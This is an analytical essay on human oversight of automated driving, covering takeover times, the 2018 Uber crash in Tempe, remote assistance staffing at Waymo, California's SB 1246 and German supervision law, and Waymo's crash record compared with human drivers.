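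This shows that the danger often continues after the human has control. It doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, because a car gaining on another usually keeps getting closer until it has braked enough. The recordings also leave out the most worrying cases, in which a driver should have taken over and never did.

### How long people take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alert or the appearance of the hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

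Times near either end of that range are poor measures of how long a driver needs. The longest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which people had no reason to hurry. Near the other end, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, which required almost no judgement. Across all the studies, the average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. People apparently respond faster when they see that they must, though they may be doing so without checking the mirror.

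Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a minority take much longer, so a warning that is just long enough for the average driver will be too short for them. This is a central complaint in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles. Researchers' recommendations for a fixed warning ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the researchers had tested different situations and disagreed about what counts as a good takeover.

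Most of this evidence comes from simulators. Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car. The review by Liang and colleagues also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average takeover times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Commuters may take longer, because they expect trouble less than people testing a car do.

For *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) had 57 drivers each take over nine times in a simulator at 100 km/h. The alert came seven seconds before the car would have reached a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but in denser traffic the drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt less safe. They generally wanted more than seven seconds, and they did best when they had five or six seconds left after taking control.

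Liang and colleagues therefore propose adjusting how early the car warns each driver. The car would predict how long the person needs to take over, then add 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is more. Someone likely to take two seconds would get 8.35 seconds of warning, and someone likely to take five would get 10.3. The drivers never tried these adjusted warnings, so the formula reflects only what they said they would like. The car would also need a reliable way to predict takeover time.

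Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a shorter warning in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, alerting people five seconds before a motorway exit or another set point, at 100 km/h. They analysed 27 of the 42 participants and found no significant difference in reaction time between watching entertainment videos and doing work tasks such as reading news and sending messages. But they measured how soon people pressed a "takeover" button, which a person can do without knowing what is on the road.

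Leaving out some participants can also make drivers look more capable than they are. Schnebelen and colleagues excluded five of their 118 participants, either for technical problems or for improper manoeuvres such as losing control of the car or not responding. This makes sense in a study of mental abilities, but a safety regulator would want to know about the drivers who performed improper manoeuvres.

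### How far the car travels

The distance a car covers before the human takes over is its speed multiplied by the time the human takes. Dividing km/h by 3.6 gives metres per second, so a car covers 13.9 metres each second at 50 km/h and 36.1 metres at 130 km/h.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Roughly the warning from the two cars that drifted out of lane | 7 m | 18 m |
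| 2.72 s | Mean of the average takeover times | 38 m | 98 m |
| 7 s | Warning in Liang and colleagues' simulator | 97 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | Minimum in the UN rule | 139 m | 361 m |
| 19.79 s | Longest average takeover time | 275 m | 715 m |

These figures assume a constant speed, and the car still has to stop afterwards. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, adds about 12 metres from 50 km/h and 80 metres from 130 km/h. A driver with an average takeover time would need about 50 metres to stop in town and 180 metres on a fast motorway.

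UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads. At first it limited these systems to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. After prompting the driver to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins a safe stop. It may begin the stop sooner if it has a severe fault.

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time and should be enough for most people who are awake. By Liang and colleagues' formula, only drivers who need more than 4.7 seconds to take over would want more than ten seconds.

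It is harder to predict ten seconds ahead that the car will need help. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in that time. A map can show the end of a motorway from much further away, but a lorry stopped just beyond a bend can be detected only at a much shorter distance. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver when a collision is imminent. If nobody responds to the alert, the car stops on its own, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes another 163 metres.

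The rule requires a human who can intervene, but it relies on the machine when time is shortest. The human is mainly useful for limits that the car can detect in advance.

### The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

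The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

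The software determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Vasquez's job was to watch the road rather than wait for an alert, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel just before the impact and braked just after it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact.

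The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations with the factory system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them, and in the other three it slowed to under 10 miles per hour before hitting her.

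The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its safety drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months before the crash, and its managers rarely checked the recordings from inside the cars. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

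In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine and the organisation behind it. She uses the term for cases in which blame falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system, so that the system's reputation survives.

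Elish's examples are older than driverless cars. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that a signal to close had been sent. Much of the early blame went to the operators. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases people made mistakes, but designers had put them in a position where such mistakes were likely.

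The Tempe crash only partly fits this pattern, because Vasquez could have put the phone away. But Uber had more and better ways to prevent the death. It could have kept the second crew member, checked the recordings, found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking working, or designed its software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The case against Vasquez was reasonable, but it was the only criminal case, even though Uber made most of the decisions that left the car depending on one bored person. A prosecutor might reply that a criminal case requires proof of an individual's carelessness, and that Vasquez's was on video while Uber's was spread over many decisions. That explains why only Vasquez was charged, but it is also how a moral crumple zone forms.

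Several studies have also found that people assign drivers of partly automated cars a disproportionate share of the blame for crashes, even when the system gave the drivers little chance to react.

### What Tesla drivers say about their own role

Ordinary drivers now do something like Vasquez's job, unpaid and in their own cars. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) examined how these drivers do it. They drew on 103 video interviews with people who used two of Tesla's level 2 systems, Autopilot and FSD Beta, the test version of Full Self-Driving. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers analysed 99 of them, leaving out four in German.

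They looked for evidence of tracking and tracing, the two conditions of meaningful human control. For tracking, they searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features, then checked whether each feature had worked as Tesla described and whether the driver had felt safe. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring worked as described and the driver felt safe in more than 80% of the passages about them.

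Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said the car braked for a vehicle the driver had not seen. Others said it braked suddenly for no visible reason, and one had to steer around a piece of wood that the car was about to run over.

To assess tracing, the researchers used Tesla's instructions to drivers, which warn that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". They looked at whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Thirty-nine drivers talked about keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 talked about keeping one hand on it. Some did only what the car could detect, including one who rested both hands under the wheel on quiet highways and jiggled it whenever a prompt appeared.

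Twenty-six drivers said their alertness depended on which system they were using, and 28 said the same of their readiness to intervene. They were generally less alert and less ready with Autopilot than with FSD Beta, and several said this was because they trusted Autopilot more. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation", because the better a machine works, the less practised and attentive its human backup is when it fails.

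Nineteen drivers said they accepted responsibility for the car. One expected to "lose in court" after blaming Autopilot for a crash. Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers understand their responsibility. That seems right, but a driver can know that a court will blame them and still not be ready to prevent the crash. A driver who accepts the blame while admiring the scenery comes close to fitting Elish's description.

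The study gives a limited picture of Tesla drivers in general. The researchers recruited participants mostly through online Tesla groups, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their safety scores. Participants were also on camera when they described how well they followed the rules. The counts include only people who raised a point, so they don't measure what share of all 99 behaved that way. Because Tesla's terms make the driver responsible, the researchers applied the tracing test only to drivers, not to Tesla's engineers, who may well know more about what the car will do.

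In an earlier analysis of the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) found seven passages in which drivers felt safe even though the car had not braked as they wanted. One driver kept a foot almost always on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and another braked when the car was slow to stop. Being able to take over helps explain why these two felt safe. It also made them safer, though it would not do the same for a driver whose feet were tucked under the seat.

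### Laws that put a person on board

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, contains the best-known legal requirement for a driver. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. This is very close to the strong command requirement.

Governments have since loosened it twice. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 allowed systems that influence how a vehicle drives, if they meet UN technical rules or the driver can override them or switch them off. A further amendment, in force since 14 July 2022, treats the requirement for a driver as met while an automated system is driving, if the system complies with national technical rules and its use complies with national law. This applies only within the country whose rules are met, so each country can now decide whether vehicles on its roads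 must have a human on board.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out what the person on board has to do. It calls this person the *user-in-charge*, meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised automated feature is switched on. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge is not guilty of the offence, and the company responsible for the system answers to the regulator. The user-in-charge still has the driver's other duties, such as insuring the car and staying sober.

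When the car asks for a takeover, the immunity lasts only until a set transition period ends. After that, the user is responsible as a driver, whether or not they have touched the wheel. The act removes much of the moral crumple zone, because nobody is to blame for driving they were not doing. But its fairness depends on the length of the transition period, and judging that length requires evidence about slow drivers that averages don't show. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the act in full in the second half of 2027. The act also allows journeys with no user-in-charge, for which a licensed operator is responsible.

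US states and cities have fought over whether to require a person on board. New York's testing law, first passed in 2017, requires a licensed person in the vehicle. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting limited commercial services outside New York City run without one, but she withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. In Boston, city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every automated vehicle, and a study of the effects before any service could start. Proposals to keep a person on board have also come up in Minneapolis.

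California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human in automated trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the state's existing regulators could handle the risks.

### The unions' case and the industry's reply

The Teamsters, a union that represents many American truck and delivery drivers, campaigned for the California bills and the Boston ordinance. Its safety argument is easiest to accept for heavy trucks, which can weigh 36 tonnes fully loaded, so a software error can kill many people at once. Sensors fail, roadworks appear overnight and police officers wave traffic through red lights, and the union wants a trained person on board to handle these situations. It also objects to companies cutting driving jobs to save on wages. Those jobs support a great many families, often those of workers without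 a university degree.

Companies reply that human drivers get tired, drunk and distracted, and that requiring one in every vehicle would lose much of the benefit of automation. A truck that needs no driver can keep going through the night without stopping for one to rest. The companies also say that long-haul firms struggle to recruit, that automation will spread slowly enough for drivers to adjust, and that it will create other jobs, such as maintenance. The industry has an obvious financial interest in avoiding the requirement, because a self-driving taxi with a paid driver on board costs more to run than an ordinary taxi.

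On safety, the evidence supports the unions for vehicles still in testing. The vehicles' faults are not yet known, and a company can train its safety drivers, keep their shifts short and check that they are watching, which Uber mostly failed to do. The argument weakens as the system improves. A driver who has to step in once in several months will be out of practice and probably thinking about something else, and the takeover studies give little reason to expect a good response within two or three seconds.

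The employment argument doesn't depend on takeover times, and it would be better to make it openly. If the aim is to protect livelihoods, a law could limit how fast companies replace drivers or require those companies to pay for retraining. It could also require an attendant, whether or not the vehicle has a steering wheel. An attendant can secure a load, help a passenger in a wheelchair, put out warning triangles and talk to the police after a crash. An attendant with a stop button could also end a journey that was going wrong, without having to watch the road for eight hours in case the software missed a pedestrian.

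## A human who helps or drives from a distance

A taxi with nobody at the wheel may still get help from a person in an office, sometimes on another continent. That person may do one of two easily confused jobs. In *remote assistance*, they give the vehicle information or advice while it drives itself. In *remote driving*, they steer and brake it.

### One request for help

Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a street where cones block its lane and a lorry is unloading on the other side. The software has detected both but cannot determine whether the street is closed, so it sends staff a request for help over the mobile network. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its software starts these exchanges. The staff do not continuously watch any car. Driverless trucks work in a similar way. Interiano's *Aurora Responses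 to Request for Information* (2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might need help.

Interiano was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the request then goes to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. The hardest involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. According to a 2024 Waymo explainer, the agent sees live images from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the software has detected, and can replay what just happened.

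The car's software stays in control of the driving while it waits for an agent to answer. Waymo says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. If the agent suggests a path, the software checks it against the current surroundings. In one Waymo video, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room and then merged at the agent's suggestion. After helping a car, the agent returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a car in another city.

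All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. His office's report on the replies, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, cites a case in which this safeguard failed. A Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information. Software can check a suggested path against a cyclist it has detected, but when it requests help because it can't determine something itself, it has much less to check the answer against.

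### Seventy people for three thousand cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents worked in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A senior group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States and deals with collisions, police and towing. The agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence and speak good English, and Waymo trains them in American road rules.

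Waymo declined to tell Markey how often its cars send requests for help, calling the figure a trade secret. The other six companies also withheld theirs. Published numbers still allow a rough upper limit on the average amount of help per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 705,600 minutes of work a week, and Waymo's cars provide about 400,000 rides a week. Even if every agent were busy every minute, they would provide an average of less than two minutes of help per ride.

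So the agents cannot be secretly driving the cars, as some people suspect they are. But the cars may still need them, because an answer that takes ten seconds may determine whether a car blocks a junction for half an hour.

### Which of the two counts as command

Remote driving is rare among these companies, and slow where it exists. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says its staff may take direct control of a taxi as a last resort, to move it out of a bad position. They can take over only when the taxi is travelling at 2 miles per hour or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a US agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Aurora and May Mobility, a shuttle company, say their staff cannot drive vehicles remotely.

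Remote assistance as Waymo describes it does not meet the strong command requirement. The agent is an adviser, because the software triggers requests for help, the agent has no brake pedal, and the car may override the agent's answer. A remote driver who watched one car for its whole trip, with working controls, would meet the requirement while the connection held. Tesla's staff don't meet it, since they can take over only when the car has almost stopped.

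Remote staff can also be empowered to stop a car at someone else's request. Since July 2026 California has required driverless car companies to keep an emergency phone line and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the car or have it move as a police officer or firefighter directs. If an official names an area for the cars to avoid, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet away from it.

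This is useful, but it is command only in the weak sense. Although it can look like the strong sense because somebody can stop the car at any moment, a person who isn't watching has no reason to stop it until the phone rings, which is too late for anything that happens in seconds.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive in person to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

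Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights on the day of the power cut. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from an agent before it goes. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting in the road for an answer.

Accounts of the scale differ. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, reports about 1,500 stalled vehicles. The committee counted stops, and one car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably much lower. Fifteen hundred cars would have been half the fleet Waymo reported for all its cities two months later.

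It is a reasonable precaution for one car to wait at a junction where the traffic lights are out until somebody confirms that it may go, but when hundreds of cars do this at once, they block the streets that ambulances need. The designers had treated human help as a backup for each car, but the cars shared one pool of agents, and the power cut affected them all at the same time.

### Why an average is a poor guide to staffing

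Suppose a company runs 300 cars, and each car makes two requests an hour that each take a remote worker one minute to handle. That is 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 10 people busy on average. Because requests arrive unevenly, a queue would build up with only 10 workers, so the company might employ 15.

Now the traffic lights fail and all 300 cars request help at once. Each request takes three minutes because the scene is confusing. Sixty workers need five batches to handle them all, so the last cars wait 12 minutes before anyone starts helping them. A hundred workers need only three batches, which cuts that wait to six minutes.

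| Workers on duty | Cars per worker | Start of the last batch |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 57 minutes |
| 60 | 5 | 12 minutes |
| 100 | 3 | 6 minutes |
| 300 | 1 | At once |

A rule of one worker to five cars would require 60 workers, and one to three would require 100. Either rule would greatly shorten the wait, but the last passengers would still sit in a junction for several minutes, and on a normal day 45 of the 60 workers, or 85 of the 100, would have nothing to do.

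Better software may be a cheaper remedy. If nine cars in ten could cross a junction with its traffic lights out without asking for help, only 30 requests would arrive, and the original 15 workers would start the last of them after three minutes. Because they work remotely, a company could also pool its staff across cities, since a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect Phoenix. Pooling wouldn't help with a fault that affects every city at once, such as a bad software update.

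### Germany's technical supervisor

A German act in force since July 2021 allows level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in operating areas that the authorities have approved, provided that a person serves remotely as "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*). German law lists the supervisor's duties.

The supervisor's two main powers are to deactivate the automated driving at any time, which passengers must also be able to do, and to approve manoeuvres. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, it must first stop safely. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it endangers nobody. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself, but must not do so if it detects a danger to people.

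Besides judging these proposals, the supervisor must switch off the automated driving when the vehicle signals that this is necessary, and assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition. After a safe stop, the supervisor must immediately contact the passengers and take any steps needed for traffic safety. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company, must ensure that someone performs these duties and have insurance that also covers the supervisor's liability.

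A 2022 regulation set the qualifications, requiring a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, a driving licence for the type of vehicle and a record of reliability. Waymo requires far less of its agents. Engineering knowledge helps in judging a warning about a failing brake circuit, but a person doesn't need a degree to decide whether a car may pass a parked lorry.

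Despite the title, the supervisor does not have to watch the vehicles continuously, and the act sets no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor. So a German fleet could have a backlog like San Francisco's. The act adds a particular person with the knowledge and power to stop the vehicle and a legal duty to use that power. This comes close to the tracing condition of meaningful human control, since the supervisor both understands the system and is accountable for it. That is a heavy burden for one employee if the company assigns them too many cars, and the insurance covers only the financial liability.

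### What survived of California's SB 1246

Senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246 was the most ambitious American attempt to regulate remote staff. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 1021. It takes effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) shows that the legislature removed much of the original bill before passing it, although the website's summary still lists a staffing ratio.

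| | Version of April 2026 | Version of May 2026 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote workers per taxi | At least 1 to 3 | At least 1 to 5 | No ratio |
| Who needs which licence | Remote drivers and assistants, a California licence | The same, and local technicians too | Remote drivers only, a licence valid in California |
| Technician at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Within a maximum time set by the state | Sent immediately, with state guidelines on arrival times |

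The ratio was dropped after the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended in June that it be removed. The case for one person to five vehicles rested on a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that people supervising automated vehicles performed best with five and could handle up to nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to interfere too much and mistook normal driving for a fault. The committee answered that more vehicles per person also seemed safe and that the technology would improve. Another objection is that Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles all the time, whereas Waymo's agents answer requests.

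The law requires each company to have enough remote staff to "immediately respond" to every call or incident for which someone requests their support, but it sets no ratio. The company must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it plans for. The state may not renew a permit or extend its operating conditions unless the company certifies that it complies. The duty to respond does not apply when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car. A long power cut can disable phone masts as well as traffic lights, so this exception may apply during the same kind of event that prompted the law.

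The law requires remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States. Waymo can therefore keep its remote assistants in the Philippines, even though, according to the law's opening findings, people who give "remote input" must be in the country too.

The strictest duties concern technicians who go to the scene. The company must send a local technician immediately after a crash or a breakdown that blocks the road, or when emergency officials ask for one. The technician must have the authority and the means to move the car or have it towed. Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each failure to send one. The penalty rises to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician.

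If a shared fault disables much of a fleet, the company must tell the local authorities where the affected cars are. An earlier draft applied this duty to any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that dispatchers might get too many notices about minor incidents, and the final text refers to a "substantial number" of cars in one area.

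### Supporters and critics of the bill

Supporters pointed to cases where a car was in the way and nobody could move it. Cortese's office cites an autonomous vehicle stranded beside a grass fire near Redwood City in August 2025, which a highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into and move. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) gives the view of California's cities that companies had no duty to send anyone, so city crews could be left to deal with a stalled car themselves.

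The SEIU also wanted the remote jobs to be based in the United States, because the cars replace American drivers. That is a legitimate aim for a union, but a weak safety argument when the worker gives advice and does not drive.

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, set out the main objections to the bill in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), which it sent to Cortese in April. It objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although they do very different jobs. It called the California licence requirement arbitrary, and said that traffic and distance would sometimes prevent a technician from arriving within ten minutes. It also argued that a fixed ratio ignored how often cars need help, which it would measure in requests per hour, trip or mile. It wanted the state to finish its own new regulations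 first.

The enacted law meets most of these objections because it drops the ratio, the ten-minute limit and the licence rule for assistants. The foundation was right about the ratio. A good rule would require fewer people for a fleet whose cars need help once a week than for one whose cars need it every hour.

But such a rule depends on knowing how often cars request help, and the companies treat that number as secret. The May version of SB 1246 would have required monthly figures on incidents in which remote workers exercised control. The final law requires quarterly reports on technicians' response times and on how companies handle emergencies and obstructions, but not on ordinary requests for help. California has rejected the crude measure of staffing without collecting the data needed for a better one. Officials could still test whether staffing is adequate by timing how long cars wait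 for an answer during a simulated power cut.

### The bill that failed in Washington, DC

*DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a revised bill in Washington, DC, by Charles Allen, a member of the city's council. The version of 9 November 2026 would have let the Department of For-Hire Vehicles set the number of vehicles per remote operator, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence. It would have capped each company at 200 cars and the whole city at 800. The transport department could have ordered a company to stop at once if its cars posed an imminent threat to the public.

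An agency can change a ratio when the cars improve, which answers the objection to fixing a number in law. But it can also come under pressure from the companies it regulates, or never act. The cap is less precise, but it limits how many cars can block the streets on the same night. None of this took effect, because a council committee voted the bill down on 12 November (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*).

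### Delay, lost connections and a partial view

A safety driver may react late but sees the road in real time, while a remote worker sees it after a short delay. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American offices and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver faces this delay twice, because the picture must reach the driver and the command must then reach the car. At 50 km/h, a car would travel about 4 metres in that time with a driver in an American office and 7 metres with one abroad, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's limit of 10 miles per hour therefore makes sense.

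The same delay matters much less for advice. The delays at Waymo's American and foreign offices differ by a tenth of a second, a gap Markey's office emphasizes, but the agent takes several seconds to study the scene. A ten-minute queue is far worse. Unusually long delays are a greater concern than typical ones. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and good advice can become wrong if the scene changes while the agent is thinking.

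If the connection fails, the remote worker can neither advise nor drive. Waymo's cars should then find a place to pull over by themselves, and German law also requires a safe stop when the radio link breaks. Stopping protects the passengers as long as the car can find a suitable place without help. But a stopped car can still block a fire station, so California's requirement to send a technician may prove more useful than its rules for remote staff.

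The partial view is harder to fix. An agent joins the scene in the middle, often with one question to answer, and won't have seen, for example, a police officer wave the previous three cars through. The cameras may not show what a person on the pavement would notice at once. Safety drivers lose attention because nothing happens for hours, while remote agents have to understand a new street every few minutes, and long shifts must make that harder. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Waymo encourages tired agents to log out and keeps each task short, but it scores them on handling time as well as correctness, which gives them a reason to answer quickly. An agent who can't tell what the picture shows should be free to leave the car where it is and call a technician, without being penalised for the extra time.

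## Whether a safer machine may replace human drivers or be made compulsory

Driverless cars have now covered enough miles for a useful comparison with human drivers. If they injure fewer people, safety is a poor reason to require a human driver, and some philosophers would eventually forbid people to drive. Whether these philosophers are right depends partly on the crash record and partly on how much weight freedom deserves.

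### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. It then weights that rate towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

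| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and its totals of crashes avoided. The intervals reflect random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but do not include any uncertainty in the human rate, so the true uncertainty is larger. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

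The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals include every crash regardless of fault, including those in which a careless driver hit a Waymo from behind.

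*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all driverless companies with that of human drivers, and finds a pattern consistent with large reductions in junction and single-vehicle crashes. But the mix doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so a company whose cars crashed twice as often as human drivers could have the same mix as Waymo.

### How far to trust the comparison

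Waymo's researchers developed the method, and Waymo chooses what to publish. The method has been peer reviewed and outsiders can download the data, but some safety advocates still call the data incomplete, as Hawkins reported when the total stood at about 170 million miles. One gap affects the most important row of the table, which contains only three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time, so a few missing reports would matter.

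A single extra crash would matter less. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a crash involving two Waymo cars in November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries and two others with less serious ones. The comparison excludes this crash because it stops in June. A fourth serious crash over the same distance would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 93%.

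The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. On the same assumptions as in the table, the interval around the 68% figure is about 60% to 76%.

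IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. These results don't contradict Waymo's, because IIHS counted less serious crashes than those in Waymo's table and covered an earlier period. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, very close to Waymo's figure.

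The researchers still had to judge which crashes people would have reported. For instance, they assumed that nobody would have called the police if somebody complained of pain but left the scene. *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) emphasizes how hard the driverless data are to sort through. IIHS says that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The evidence therefore supports a conclusion about Waymo, not about driverless cars in general.

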